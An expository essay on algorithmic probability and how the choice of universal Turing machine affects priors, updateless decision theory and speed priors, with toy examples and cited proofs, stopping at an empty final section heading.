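# Measures over computations and the choice of universal Turing machine: what depends on the machine in prediction and in decision

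## Universal machines, weights on programs, and deciding without updating

A measure over computations assigns weights to all possible computer programs, or to the worlds that those programs generate. In the best-known measures, longer programs get less weight, so a world with short, simple laws counts for more than a world that only a long program can produce. In prediction, the weights serve as prior probabilities, which are the probabilities of each hypothesis before any data come in. Some decision theories use the same weights to set how much each possible world counts in an agent's choices. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and there are infinitely many computers to choose from.

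Ray Solomonoff introduced weights of this kind in 1964 as a theory of induction, and Leonid Levin gave them a rigorous foundation a few years later, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff induction*. Schmidhuber (1997) applied them to whole universes in *A Computer Scientist’s View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. In *ANNOUNCE* (1998), the computer engineer Wei Dai invited readers to join a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In 2009 he proposed a decision theory for agents with preferences over programs.

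### Universal machines

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer: a device with a finite list of rules that reads symbols from a tape and writes symbols in response. Most such machines do a single job. A universal machine can do the job of every other machine, once it receives a fixed translating prefix. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the condition as

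U(⟨T⟩ω) = T(ω),

where U is the universal machine, T is any other machine, ⟨T⟩ is a string of bits that describes T, and ω is whatever input follows. A laptop that runs an emulator for an old games console is a homely example. The emulator is the prefix, the games are ω, and the emulator is the same size however long the game is.

We can turn any universal machine U into a new one by adding a rule about the first bit of the input. If that bit is 0, the new machine treats the rest of the input as U would. If it is 1, the new machine prints the text of *Moby-Dick* and stops. The new machine is still universal, because the prefix 0⟨T⟩ does for it what ⟨T⟩ did for U. But the novel, which presumably needs a program of a million bits or more on an ordinary machine, now has a program one bit long. Any other finite text could take the novel's place, and each text yields a different machine. These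 machines are contrived, but the definition of universality doesn't exclude them. We must therefore fix one universal machine, called the reference machine, before we can speak of "the length of a program".

### From lengths to weights

If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). This probability could serve as the program's weight, but the weights would have an infinite sum if every string of bits counted as a program. There would be 2^n programs of n bits, so the programs of each length would have a total weight of one.

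The remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a separate end marker, so no complete program is the beginning of another. The weights then sum to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality. The weight of a program of ℓ bits, 2^(−ℓ), is the probability that an endless series of fair coin tosses begins with that program. No series can begin with two different programs, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities therefore belong to mutually exclusive events and cannot add up to more than one.

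A made-up machine with four programs is enough to show all the quantities at work.

| Program | Weight | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints 0101 and stops |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints 1111 and stops |
| 110 | 1/8 | prints 0101 and stops |
| 111 | 1/8 | runs for ever and prints nothing |

(The machine is not universal, as four programs are far too few, but the definitions carry over unchanged.)

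The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. On the toy machine, 0101 has complexity 1 and 1111 has complexity 2. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Coin tosses produce this string directly with probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), but on a realistic machine they are far more likely to produce a short program that prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings of n bits can have one. For a saving of more than ten bits, that is less than one string in a thousand. Schmidhuber applies the same count to universes and concludes that almost all possible histories are irregular and very few have compact laws.

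The universal distribution gives an object credit for all its programs, and not only for the shortest:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that outputs x and stops.

The weight m(x) is the chance that the reference machine prints x when its input is random bits. On the toy machine, m(0101) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and m(1111) = 1/4. The second, longer program for 0101 adds fairly little to its weight, and the same holds in general. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states Levin's coding theorem with its constants: m(x) lies between c₁·2^(−K(x)) and c₂·2^(−K(x)), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the reference machine and not on x. Writers in the field therefore often speak as if the shortest program alone fixed the weight. Forecasting uses a related quantity, M(x), which is the chance that the output *begins* with x. After seeing x, the forecaster gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x).

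The toy weights of 5/8 and 1/4 add up to 7/8. The missing eighth belongs to program 111, which never stops. Every universal machine has programs like that, so m is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than one. These programs also make m impossible to compute exactly, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Watching program 111 run for a million steps, for example, would not reveal whether its eighth will go to 0101, to 1111 or to no output. One can only approximate m from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the total for x whenever a program p prints x and stops.

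### Why weigh worlds at all?

In ordinary decision theory, one world is real and the weights express the agent's uncertainty about which one it is. Weights on computations look much stranger if every computation is realised somewhere. Schmidhuber describes a single program that could run them all. It runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second of the remaining steps, and so on, so that every step of every computable universe is eventually computed. This program is very short, whereas a program that produced just one universe, with all of its particular noise, would usually be far longer.

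If all these worlds exist, there is no fact about which one is the real one, but an agent still has to choose what to do. Its decision procedure may run in many of the worlds, and a choice that gains ten units of value in one may lose four in another. Whether the choice is a good one depends on how much each world counts, which their existence alone does not determine. In the thread *Re: Turing vs math* on Dai's mailing list, a participant argued that a program that creates everything likewise does not help predict a particular universe without a prior over universes.

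A measure cannot weight all worlds equally either, because there are infinitely many programs and any equal positive weight would add up to infinity. If the weights sum to at most one, at most a thousand programs can have a weight of a thousandth or more. The weights must therefore approach zero as programs get longer, though they need not fall at the rate 2^(−length), or even steadily.

Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* takes the universal distribution as the basic fact about what exists and defines an object's measure as the fraction of input programs that print it. For an observer, the program must also contain a locator, which specifies where the observer is in the computed world. Dai's decision theory assumes less. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that a general theory should by default cover all mathematical structures, either because nobody can rule out that they all exist,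 or because an agent might have preferences about them directly, whether or not they exist.

### The updateless agent

Dai's agent is an algorithm with a list of programs that it cares about. Some of those programs call the algorithm as a subroutine, so what it outputs affects how they run. The agent looks for the best policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation. In its simplest form the instruction is:

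choose the policy π that maximises Σ m(w)·u(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Here m(w) is the weight of world w, and u(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. An agent is updateless if it decides this way, using its initial weights even after it makes an observation.

The formula is a special case of a more general one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

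EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E),

where E is a list of complete histories, one for each program, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run in just that way if the agent adopted f. This M has nothing to do with the universal distribution. It covers the agent's uncertainty about how known programs behave, since even an agent that can read a program may be unable to work out its result. The weights on worlds sit inside U. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, Dai points out, they come apart into a weight wᵢ for each program and a utility uᵢ for its history, so that U(E) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(Eᵢ). Put this into McAllister's formula, suppose that the agent can work out how every program runs under every policy, and the simpler formula results. Nothing in the derivation requires wᵢ to be 2^(−length). The theory takes the weights as an input, and the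 universal distribution is one candidate for the job.

Dai's first version chose only the best output for the current input, rather than a whole policy, and Dai later found a case that it could not handle. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B without communicating, and they earn ten dollars each if their picks differ. Copy 1, reasoning only about its own input, cannot determine what copy 2 will do. An agent that compares whole policies can choose "A if 1, B if 2", and both copies will follow it because they run the same calculation and break ties the same way.

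An agent that conditions on what it sees works in the opposite order. It makes its observation, drops every world that does not fit, rescales the remaining weights and then looks for the best action; *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats both kinds of agent as scoring decision rules, one with the current observation as a condition and the other without. Usually they act alike. If what the agent does on one observation affects only the worlds where it makes that observation, the updateless sum splits into a separate piece for each observation, and the conditioning agent maximises the same piece divided by a constant. The two part ways when the action that an agent *would* take on some observation has effects in worlds where it never makes that observation, as happens with accurate predictors. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision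 Theory*, describe a blackmailer who can foresee an agent's behaviour from its source code. The blackmailer has a virus that would cost the agent at least $150 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would then pay $100 million to disarm it. Once the virus is out, the conditioning agent compares the two losses and pays, which is exactly why the blackmailer released it. The updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing, sees that the second keeps the virus from ever being released, and refuses. (Counterfactual mugging, where a predictor's reward in one world depends on a payment in another, has the same structure.)

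### Where the machine comes in

The updateless formula needs a measure, and a measure based on program length needs a reference machine. The universal distribution was attractive partly because it seemed to remove the need to choose a prior, a choice that has no absolute justification on the Bayesian view Sterkenburg describes. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai doubts that it does, because a prior for an agent that has observed nothing ought to express total ignorance, yet the universal distribution contains information about which machine was used to define it. Dai asks, "Where did that information come from?" *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its own use of Solomonoff's prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

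Schmidhuber considered the choice of universal machine unimportant because, by the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) instead set out a theory that derives an observer's chances from algorithmic probability, and they limit its statistical claims to those that hold for every universal machine. An agent cannot always avoid the choice in this way, because it has to act, and which action is best may depend on the machine.

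If we rewire the toy machine so that program 0 prints 1111 and program 10 prints 0101, and change nothing else, the weight of 0101 drops from 5/8 to 3/8 and the weight of 1111 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Suppose the two strings stand for two worlds, and an agent must choose between a policy that does one unit of good in the 0101 world and a policy that does one unit of good in the 1111 world. The agent should choose the first policy on the original machine and the second on the rewired machine, though nothing in either world has changed. Unless there is a reason to prefer one machine to the other, the right decision depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

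## How far the weights move when the machine changes

Rewiring the toy machine turned odds of 5 to 2 in favour of 0101 into odds of 4 to 3 against it, a shift by a factor of 10/3. Such shifts have no limit between machines that are not universal, since one machine may have no program for a string that another prints at once. Two universal machines can each run the other's programs, which limits the shift between them.

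### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, discussed how far predictions depend on the exact machine, but with few rigorous results. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, proved a limit on this dependence and called the result the "fundamental theorem". It is now usually called the invariance theorem, and *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits it to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

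For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

For the proof, let e be the shortest prefix that makes U emulate V, and let c be its length. Let q be the shortest program for x on V, so q is K_V(x) bits long. Given e followed by q, U does what V would do with q and prints x. This program has c + K_V(x) bits, so U's shortest program for x is no longer than that. The prefix e is the same for every x, so c does not depend on x.

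The number c is a compiler constant. If the machines swap roles, we get a second one, c', which is the length of the shortest prefix that makes V emulate U. The two together confine the complexity from both sides:

K_V(x) − c' ≤ K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves the theorem with a machine whose prefix length we can count. The prefix is the target machine's number in a list of all Turing machines, written in a code that marks its own end. A number with ten binary digits takes 21 bits: ten 1s to give the length, a 0 to end the run of 1s, and the ten digits themselves.

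The theorem depends on the fixed prefix. The lecture notes describe a machine that can simulate every other machine but accepts program number q only as a row of q ones. A 20-bit program may become a row of about a million ones, and the row grows exponentially with the length of the program, so no constant bounds the added length. Some authors would call this machine universal, but the definition used here excludes it because the original program must follow the prefix unaltered.

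The same prefix gives the limit on weights. Each program p for x on V becomes the program ep on U, which is c bits longer and therefore has 2^(−c) times the weight. Adding up over all the programs for x gives m_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·m_V(x), and the same argument with the machines swapped gives m_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c')·m_U(x). Hence

2^(−c) ≤ m_U(x)/m_V(x) ≤ 2^(c').

A switch from V to U can divide a weight by at most 2^c and multiply it by at most 2^(c').

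### A constant with no ceiling

For any two fixed machines, the same c works for every object. But if we fix the object and vary the machines, c has no upper limit. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, notes that for any sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity. The difference in a particular sequence's complexity between two machines can be "literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it in *Solomonoff induction*, and so can the ratio between its probabilities.

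Sterkenburg explains that, for two fixed machines, the difference in average complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. Suppose that both compiler constants are 1,000 bits and the sequence has a million bits. The two complexities then differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol, which hardly matters to someone measuring how compressible the sequence is. But the weights that the two machines give the whole sequence may still differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

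Kolmogorov knew that the theorem is useful only for large quantities, and considered it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. But for long texts, he expected "reasonable" programming methods to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be practically unique. In tests at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, and the results gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter. If the novel has about three million letters, its complexity is at most a few million bits, and a disagreement of a few hundred bits would be roughly one part in ten thousand.

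If changing the machine changes the length of a string's shortest program by 300 bits, it changes the string's weight by a factor of 2^300, about 2 × 10^90, and the factor is just as large for a long novel as for a short one. The lecture notes call the choice of machine irrelevant for strings that are long enough, and give the shortest Lisp and Python programs for a string as an example. That is true of program lengths, because the constant becomes a small part of the total. It is a good defence of Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of information, but it doesn't carry over to weights.

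For short strings, the choice of machine is a problem even when we compare only program lengths. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that different machines may assign short strings different complexities, "or even different orders", so the simpler of two strings on one machine may be the more complex on another. Kolmogorov saw that fixing a particular programming method would remove the indeterminacy, but doubted that anyone could fix one without "explicit arbitrariness".

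### Comparing two worlds

A single weight tells an agent little. If a new machine halved the weight of every world, no choice would change. What matters is the weight of one world relative to another, and here both compiler constants count, because the switch may raise one weight and lower the other. The weight of x can rise by a factor of up to 2^(c'), while the weight of y falls by a factor of up to 2^c. So the odds between x and y, m(x)/m(y), can shift by a factor of up to

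2^(c + c').

With a 100-bit emulator in each direction, this factor is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. 100 bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which would be very short for an emulator.

The bound also implies that if a world x is simpler than a world y on V by more than c + c' bits, then x is simpler on U too. This is because the complexity of x on U is at most K_V(x) + c, and the complexity of y on U is at least K_V(y) − c'. If the gap is smaller than c + c' bits, the theorem doesn't determine which world is simpler on U.

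Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates how close real machines can come to the bound with a cleaner version of the *Moby-Dick* machine. The example uses a universal machine of some natural, simple design and a string s produced by a million tosses of a fair coin. This string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its weight on the normal machine is about 2^(−1,000,000). The altered machine prints s on input 0, and after a leading 1 it runs the rest of the input as the normal machine would.

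On the altered machine, the weight of s is more than 1/2, because the program 0 alone contributes 1/2. Every other string loses half its weight, because each of its programs is now one bit longer. The odds among those other strings therefore stay the same, and we could compare these odds for many strings without noticing a difference between the two machines.

The two compiler constants are very unequal. The altered machine needs one bit, the leading 1, to emulate the normal machine, but the normal machine needs about a million bits to emulate the altered one. The invariance theorem shows that this second constant can't be made much smaller. The string s has complexity 1 on the altered machine and about 1,000,000 on the normal machine, and the theorem limits the difference to the compiler constant, so the constant is at least about 999,999. The odds between s and any other string shift by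 a factor of about 2^1,000,000, which is nearly all that the bound allows.

Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better answer than 1/2 for the weight of a random string, but points out that in the theory "all the universal computers are created equal". The mismatch between the two constants suggests that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to emulate, and Müller tries to rank machines on this basis, using a random walk over them.

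The mismatch is no help in choosing between two altered machines, however. Take two independent random strings, s and t, of 100 bits each. Machine A prints s on input 0, machine B prints t on input 0, and after a leading 1 both behave like the normal machine. Apart from a few bits of overhead, the weights are these:

| String | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| s | just over 1/2 | about 2^(−101) |
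| t | about 2^(−101) | just over 1/2 |

The odds favour s by about 2^100 to 1 on A and favour t by the same margin on B, so switching machines changes them by a factor of about 2^200. To emulate B, machine A needs a 1 to reach the normal machine, followed by an emulator that contains t. This takes 100 bits plus the length of the instructions, and emulating A on B takes the same number. Compiler constants only a little over 100 bits can therefore turn near certainty of one outcome into near certainty of the other.

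### Finney's coin

Finney's message to Dai's mailing list, *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), raised the same difficulty for the view that the universal distribution determines what observers should expect to see. Finney acknowledged that the distributions from different machines agree up to a constant, but worried that this was "not enough", because which of two objects has the higher measure may depend on the machine. Finney wrote that two machines "can't both be right" if heads is more likely than tails on one and less likely on the other.

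A coin toss is a particularly hard case. Suppose two possible observers have identical histories up to the toss, after which one sees heads and the other sees tails. Their descriptions can share almost everything, so we would expect a natural machine to give them nearly equal weights. But to get the chance of heads right, we need the ratio of the weights to within a few per cent. A machine that doubles the weight of the heads observer relative to the other changes the chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Agreement between machines to within a factor of 2^200 therefore puts almost no constraint on that chance.

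How damaging this is depends on what the weights are for. Two people with different priors can disagree about a coin without either being mistaken, and their forecasts will usually converge as they see more data. Finney could not give this reply, because on Finney's view the measure is a fact about what exists, and the chance of an experience should follow from it. That seems to require one correct machine. Finney accepted this and hoped that some universal Turing machine (UTM) would one day turn out to be the obvious "unit UTM", of which all the others are variants, but admitted that this might sound unlikely. Müller also saw a need to eliminate the machine-dependent constants in applications to physics and artificial intelligence, where the strings are often short.

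### Can a different construction avoid the choice?

One might suspect that the trouble comes from defining the prior with a machine in the first place. Levin had another construction, which takes a list of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, ν₁, ν₂ and so on, and mixes them:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(x).

The formula contains no reference machine. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about how the data arise, and wᵢ is its prior weight. The weights must be positive and add up to at most one, and a program must also be able to approximate them from below.

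Mathematicians had long known that Levin's mixtures and Solomonoff's priors agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors (apart from a technicality about the empty string). To show that every Solomonoff prior is a mixture, we sort the universal machine's programs by their prefixes. Each prefix selects one machine to emulate, and that machine, given random bits, generates one of the semimeasures. The prior is therefore a mixture in which each prefix adds 2^(−length of the prefix) to the weight of its semimeasure. To show that every mixture is a Solomonoff prior, we start with the weights and build a universal machine with prefixes to match. A semimeasure of weight 3/8, for example, could have one prefix of two bits and another of three,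 since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

Levin's construction therefore still requires a choice of machine, and choosing a reference machine means choosing prior weights for hypotheses. Suppose someone wants to give a peculiar but computable theory of the weather a weight of 0.99 before seeing any data. As long as every other hypothesis keeps some positive weight, and a program can approximate the weights, there is a universal machine whose prior gives the theory exactly that weight.

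The fair coin that supplies the random input might also seem arbitrary. Solomonoff chose it because we have no grounds to prefer one input to another of the same length. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) considers replacing the coin with a source of bits that follows any computable, continuous probability measure. Continuous means that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. One such source is a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. With this coin, the input begins with ten 1s about 35% of the time and with ten 0s once in ten billion times, so two programs of the same length can have very different weights.

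On any one machine, the biased coin generally gives a different prior from the fair coin. But Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine with a biased coin, another universal machine gives the identical prior with a fair coin, and vice versa, so the two coins give the same set of priors across all universal machines. For measures that give some finite strings probability zero, we may use only machines whose prefixes all have positive probability. The proof extends the argument about mixtures. We build a new machine whose prefixes have the same probabilities under the fair coin as the original machine's prefixes have under the biased coin. The hard part is ensuring that the new machine is still universal, for which Sterkenburg uses a fixed-point theorem.

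So the coin adds no arbitrariness beyond that of the machine. But the result also weakens two familiar arguments for the universal distribution, that it treats all inputs of equal length alike and that it favours short descriptions, as Occam's razor recommends. Both properties come from the fair coin, and we can obtain the same priors without it. Sterkenburg suggests that they are artefacts of one way of writing the definition. The 2017 paper gives a similar reply to Hutter's argument that the mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is best because these weights are at least a constant fraction of any other permissible weights. Sterkenburg shows that every one of the mixtures can be rewritten with weights that have this property.

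A third definition of a universal prior is not equivalent to the other two. It requires only dominance. The prior must itself be a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and for every other such semimeasure ν there must be a positive constant c_ν such that the prior gives each x at least c_ν·ν(x). All of Solomonoff's priors satisfy this definition, but Wood and colleagues found dominant semimeasures that no universal machine produces.

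The difference lies in the probability that the output stops. On a universal machine, some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x) is larger than M(x0) + M(x1). This shortfall has a lower bound for each length n. Some prefix runs whatever program follows it until n bits of output have appeared and then halts. Its length is K(n) plus a constant, so at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)) of the weight of every n-bit string goes to programs that stop there. To get a prior without this shortfall at the first bit, Wood and colleagues took a dominant semimeasure, gave 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 each as the first bit, and halved the weights of all longer strings. The new prior still dominates everything the old one did, with constants half as large. But its probabilities for the first bit add up to exactly one, which is impossible for the prior of a universal machine.

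Any two dominant priors, whether or not they come from a machine, agree up to constant factors because each dominates the other. Wood and colleagues observe that dominance is enough for the proofs of convergence, and they leave open whether Solomonoff's narrower class has any advantage over other dominant priors.

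## Speed priors and other measures: a second choice on top of the machine

All the priors discussed so far penalise a program for its length but not for its running time. A world with a 100-bit program gets the same weight whether the program prints the world's history in a second or takes longer than the age of our universe. Giving slow computations less weight requires a different formula, and so does giving some weight to worlds that no computer could generate. To define a measure over computations, we therefore have to choose both a reference machine and the kind of measure to define on it.

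### Running every program against a clock

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber looks for the fastest way to compute every computable universe. The simple scheme described earlier gives program number k one step in every 2^k. A 20-bit program may be number one million in the list, so it would wait about 2^1,000,000 steps between turns. A better scheme, called FAST, adapts Levin's search method and works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits a budget of 2^(i−ℓ) steps. The next phase restarts these programs from the beginning with their budgets doubled.

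A 3-bit program that needs 10 steps to print its output gets 2^3 = 8 steps in phase 6, which is too few, and 2^4 = 16 in phase 7, when it finishes. Either adding one bit to its length or doubling its running time would delay it by one phase. If program p takes t(p, x) steps to print x, it first prints x in phase ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x), rounded up. The smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs that print x is Levin's time-penalised complexity, Kt(x).

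The speed prior turns these phases into weights. Schmidhuber postulates that everything that takes longer than t to compute in this way should have a total weight inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i)·Sᵢ(x), summed over all phases i.

Here Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs whose output begins with x by the end of their budget in phase i.

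We can also sample from this prior by tossing a coin. We toss it until heads comes up, and if that takes i tosses, we set a limit of 2^i steps. Whenever the machine needs to read another bit of program, we toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the limit. Each bit therefore halves both the probability of sampling that program and the number of steps it may run.

Schmidhuber defends the postulate by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all universes with limited resources. Such a programmer would choose the fastest method and be unlikely to reach the very late phases. This supports the prior only if we already think that something with limited resources computes our world. The prior also has consequences that physicists could in principle test. It implies, for example, that particle decay can't be truly random and must come from a short, fast pseudo-random generator that nobody has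 noticed yet.

### Two ways of penalising time

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote Schmidhuber's formula so that length and time appear separately. Up to a constant factor, it is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p for x.

The program p first prints x in phase i, where i is about ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x). The weight of that phase, 2^(−i), is about 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x), and the program's own factor of 2^(−ℓ(p)) multiplies this weight. The later phases run p again and together add the same amount, which only changes the constant.

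They also proposed a variant in which length counts once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

Under both priors, the total weight of all outputs that take more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t. Both also ensure that if some program prints a sequence quickly, the contribution of much slower programs vanishes as the sequence grows. Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with these two properties.

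The two priors differ in how well they predict random data. Any particular sequence of n fair coin tosses has probability 2^(−n), and S_Kt gives it at least that much divided by a polynomial in n. For S_Fast, the same argument gives a lower bound of only about 2^(−2n), because a program that spells out the tosses is penalized twice for each one. Filan and colleagues used the stronger bound to show that S_Kt predicts well whenever a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. Over n steps, its expected loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities by at most order √(n log n). They had no such result for S_Fast on random data, and suspected that none holds. For both priors, the number of errors grows only like log n if the sequence is deterministic and a program can compute it in polynomial time.

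The known method for approximating S_Fast takes exponential time, while the one for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. Neither has a polynomial-time approximation of any fixed accuracy. If one existed, we could use it to build a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit to which it assigns lower probability. Its predictions would then be wrong at every step, but it should make only about log n errors on the first n bits of a sequence that can be computed in polynomial time.

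These results may help someone choose a forecasting method, but they don't show how much a slow world *ought* to count. Speed priors also raise a problem for an agent that weighs whole worlds, though not for a forecaster. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so the weight of a history's first n bits goes to zero as n grows, and every endless history has weight zero. Before using a speed prior in a decision, we therefore have to choose the point in a world's history at which to stop counting steps.

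### Emulation takes time too

Schmidhuber remarks that if a speed prior on some machine generated our universe, the prior on our own machine would not be essentially different. Whether he is right depends on how long one machine takes to emulate another.

Suppose that U can emulate V after a prefix of c bits, and that it needs k steps for each step of V. A program p that prints x in t steps contributes 2^(−ℓ(p))/t to the S_Kt weight of x on V. On U, the same program with the prefix in front contributes

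2^(−c−ℓ(p)) / (k·t),

which is smaller by a factor of k·2^c. This factor is the same for every program, so the invariance theorem survives with a somewhat larger constant. (With S_Fast the factor is k·2^(2c), since the prefix also counts twice.)

Now suppose that U needs k·t² steps to emulate t steps of V. The contribution becomes

2^(−c−ℓ(p)) / (k·t²),

and the factor is k·2^c·t. It now depends on the running time, which differs from world to world and has no upper limit, so no constant can bound it. For a computation of t = 10^12 steps, the extra factor is a trillion, as if the program had become 40 bits longer. Each time the computation gets a thousand times longer, the equivalent of another ten bits is lost. The loss could be smaller than this if U has a faster way of its own to produce x, but emulation guarantees no more.

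Both kinds of slowdown occur between standard models of computation. If two Turing machines have the same number of tapes, the emulator can carry a small table of the other machine's rules along with its head, and the slowdown is a constant factor. A two-tape machine can emulate t steps of a machine with any larger number of tapes in about t·log t steps. For t = 10^12, the extra factor of log t is only about 40, or a little over five bits, but it too grows without limit. A one-tape machine can take about t² steps to emulate a machine with more tapes, and for some tasks this slowdown is unavoidable. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a two-tape machine can copy the string and run its heads over the two copies in opposite directions, which takes a few times n steps. A one-tape machine must carry symbols back and forth across the string, which takes on the order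 of n² steps.

Filan and colleagues assume only that emulation has polynomial overhead, which covers all of these cases. Their loss bounds can absorb this overhead because a factor polynomial in n adds only a term of order log n to the logarithm of a weight.

Even a polynomial limit is in doubt for quantum computers, because no known method lets an ordinary computer emulate every quantum computation without an exponential slowdown. In Serious Science, Schmidhuber uses the speed prior to predict that large-scale quantum computation, of the kind that could break cryptographic codes, will not work well because it would take too much computation. This prediction assumes a classical reference machine. If the reference machine were a quantum computer, worlds with working quantum computers would take little computation to run, and the prior would no longer be a reason to doubt them.

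### A slow world against a fast one

Suppose that, on a fixed machine, world A has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, and world B has a 115-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps. We ignore all other programs for these worlds. The universal distribution gives A more weight because its program is 15 bits shorter. S_Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length and gives more weight to the world with the lower total. The totals are 140 for A and 135 for B, so B gets more weight. S_Fast also adds this logarithm but counts the length twice. The totals are then 240 for A and 250 for B, so A gets more weight.

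Now let a slower machine emulate the first one, with a quadratic slowdown and no shortcuts. The running times become 2^80 and 2^40 steps. The odds are as follows:

| Measure | First machine | Slower machine |
|---|---|---|
| Universal distribution | 32,768 to 1 for A | 32,768 to 1 for A |
| S_Fast | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |
| S_Kt | 32 to 1 for B | about 34 million to 1 for B |

S_Fast changes its ranking only because of running time. Both worlds need the same compiler prefix on the slower machine, so the compiler constant cancels out of the odds. An agent that wants to discount slow worlds must therefore choose how heavily to discount them, and it then has a reason to care about details of the reference machine, such as the number of tapes, that hardly matter if only program length counts.

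### Machines that correct their output

Speed priors reduce the weight of worlds that are hard to compute. Schmidhuber also considered the opposite change, giving weight to worlds that an ordinary machine could never print.

The ordinary machine here is a monotone machine, which can't change a bit once it has printed it. An enumerable output machine may change what it has printed, as long as the output never moves backwards in alphabetical order. A general machine may rewrite its output freely, but the output counts only if each bit eventually stops changing. The machine need not signal when a bit has reached its final value.

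The standard example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a given universal machine halts when its input is random bits. A monotone machine can't compute the digits of Ω, because it can't determine whether another program will halt later and raise the total. The shortest program that makes it print the first n binary digits has about n bits, which is little better than listing them. An enumerable output machine can write down its current estimate and raise it each time another program halts. Apart from a short fixed program, it needs only the number n. For the first million digits, n takes 41 bits in the self-delimiting code described earlier, while the monotone machine needs about a million bits.

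Each of the three classes has its own universal machines and invariance theorem, so changing the machine within a class alters weights by at most a constant factor, but there is no such limit between classes. The ratio between the two weights for the first n digits of Ω grows roughly like 2^n, because a monotone machine cannot change what it has already printed. Schmidhuber proves that the gap between enumerable output machines and general machines is also unbounded.

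The wider classes bring new problems. With general machines, no method can decide whether an arbitrary program's output will settle, even if the method may change its answer finitely many times. The weights are also not describable, meaning that even a general machine cannot approximate them all.

Schmidhuber includes a proof by Hutter that, among the weightings that a program can approximate by estimates that move up and down before they settle, none dominates all the others. Mixing them therefore cannot produce a universal weighting of the same kind, as Levin's mixture did for weightings that a program can approximate from below. Given a candidate P, we divide the strings into blocks, with more than 2n strings in block n. In each block, we find the string that P weights least and give it n times that weight. The new weighting's total stays within bounds, because n times the smallest weight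 in a block is less than half of the block's total under P. But it exceeds P by a factor of about n on the chosen string in block n, so no constant makes P dominate it. (The full proof works with successive approximations to P.) Without a universal weighting at this level, there is nothing for an invariance theorem to apply to.

Schmidhuber considers the speed prior the most plausible of these measures. Observation may be unable to confirm or rule out the wider measures, because no finite test can show that certain describable patterns are not random noise.

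### Halting oracles and set theory

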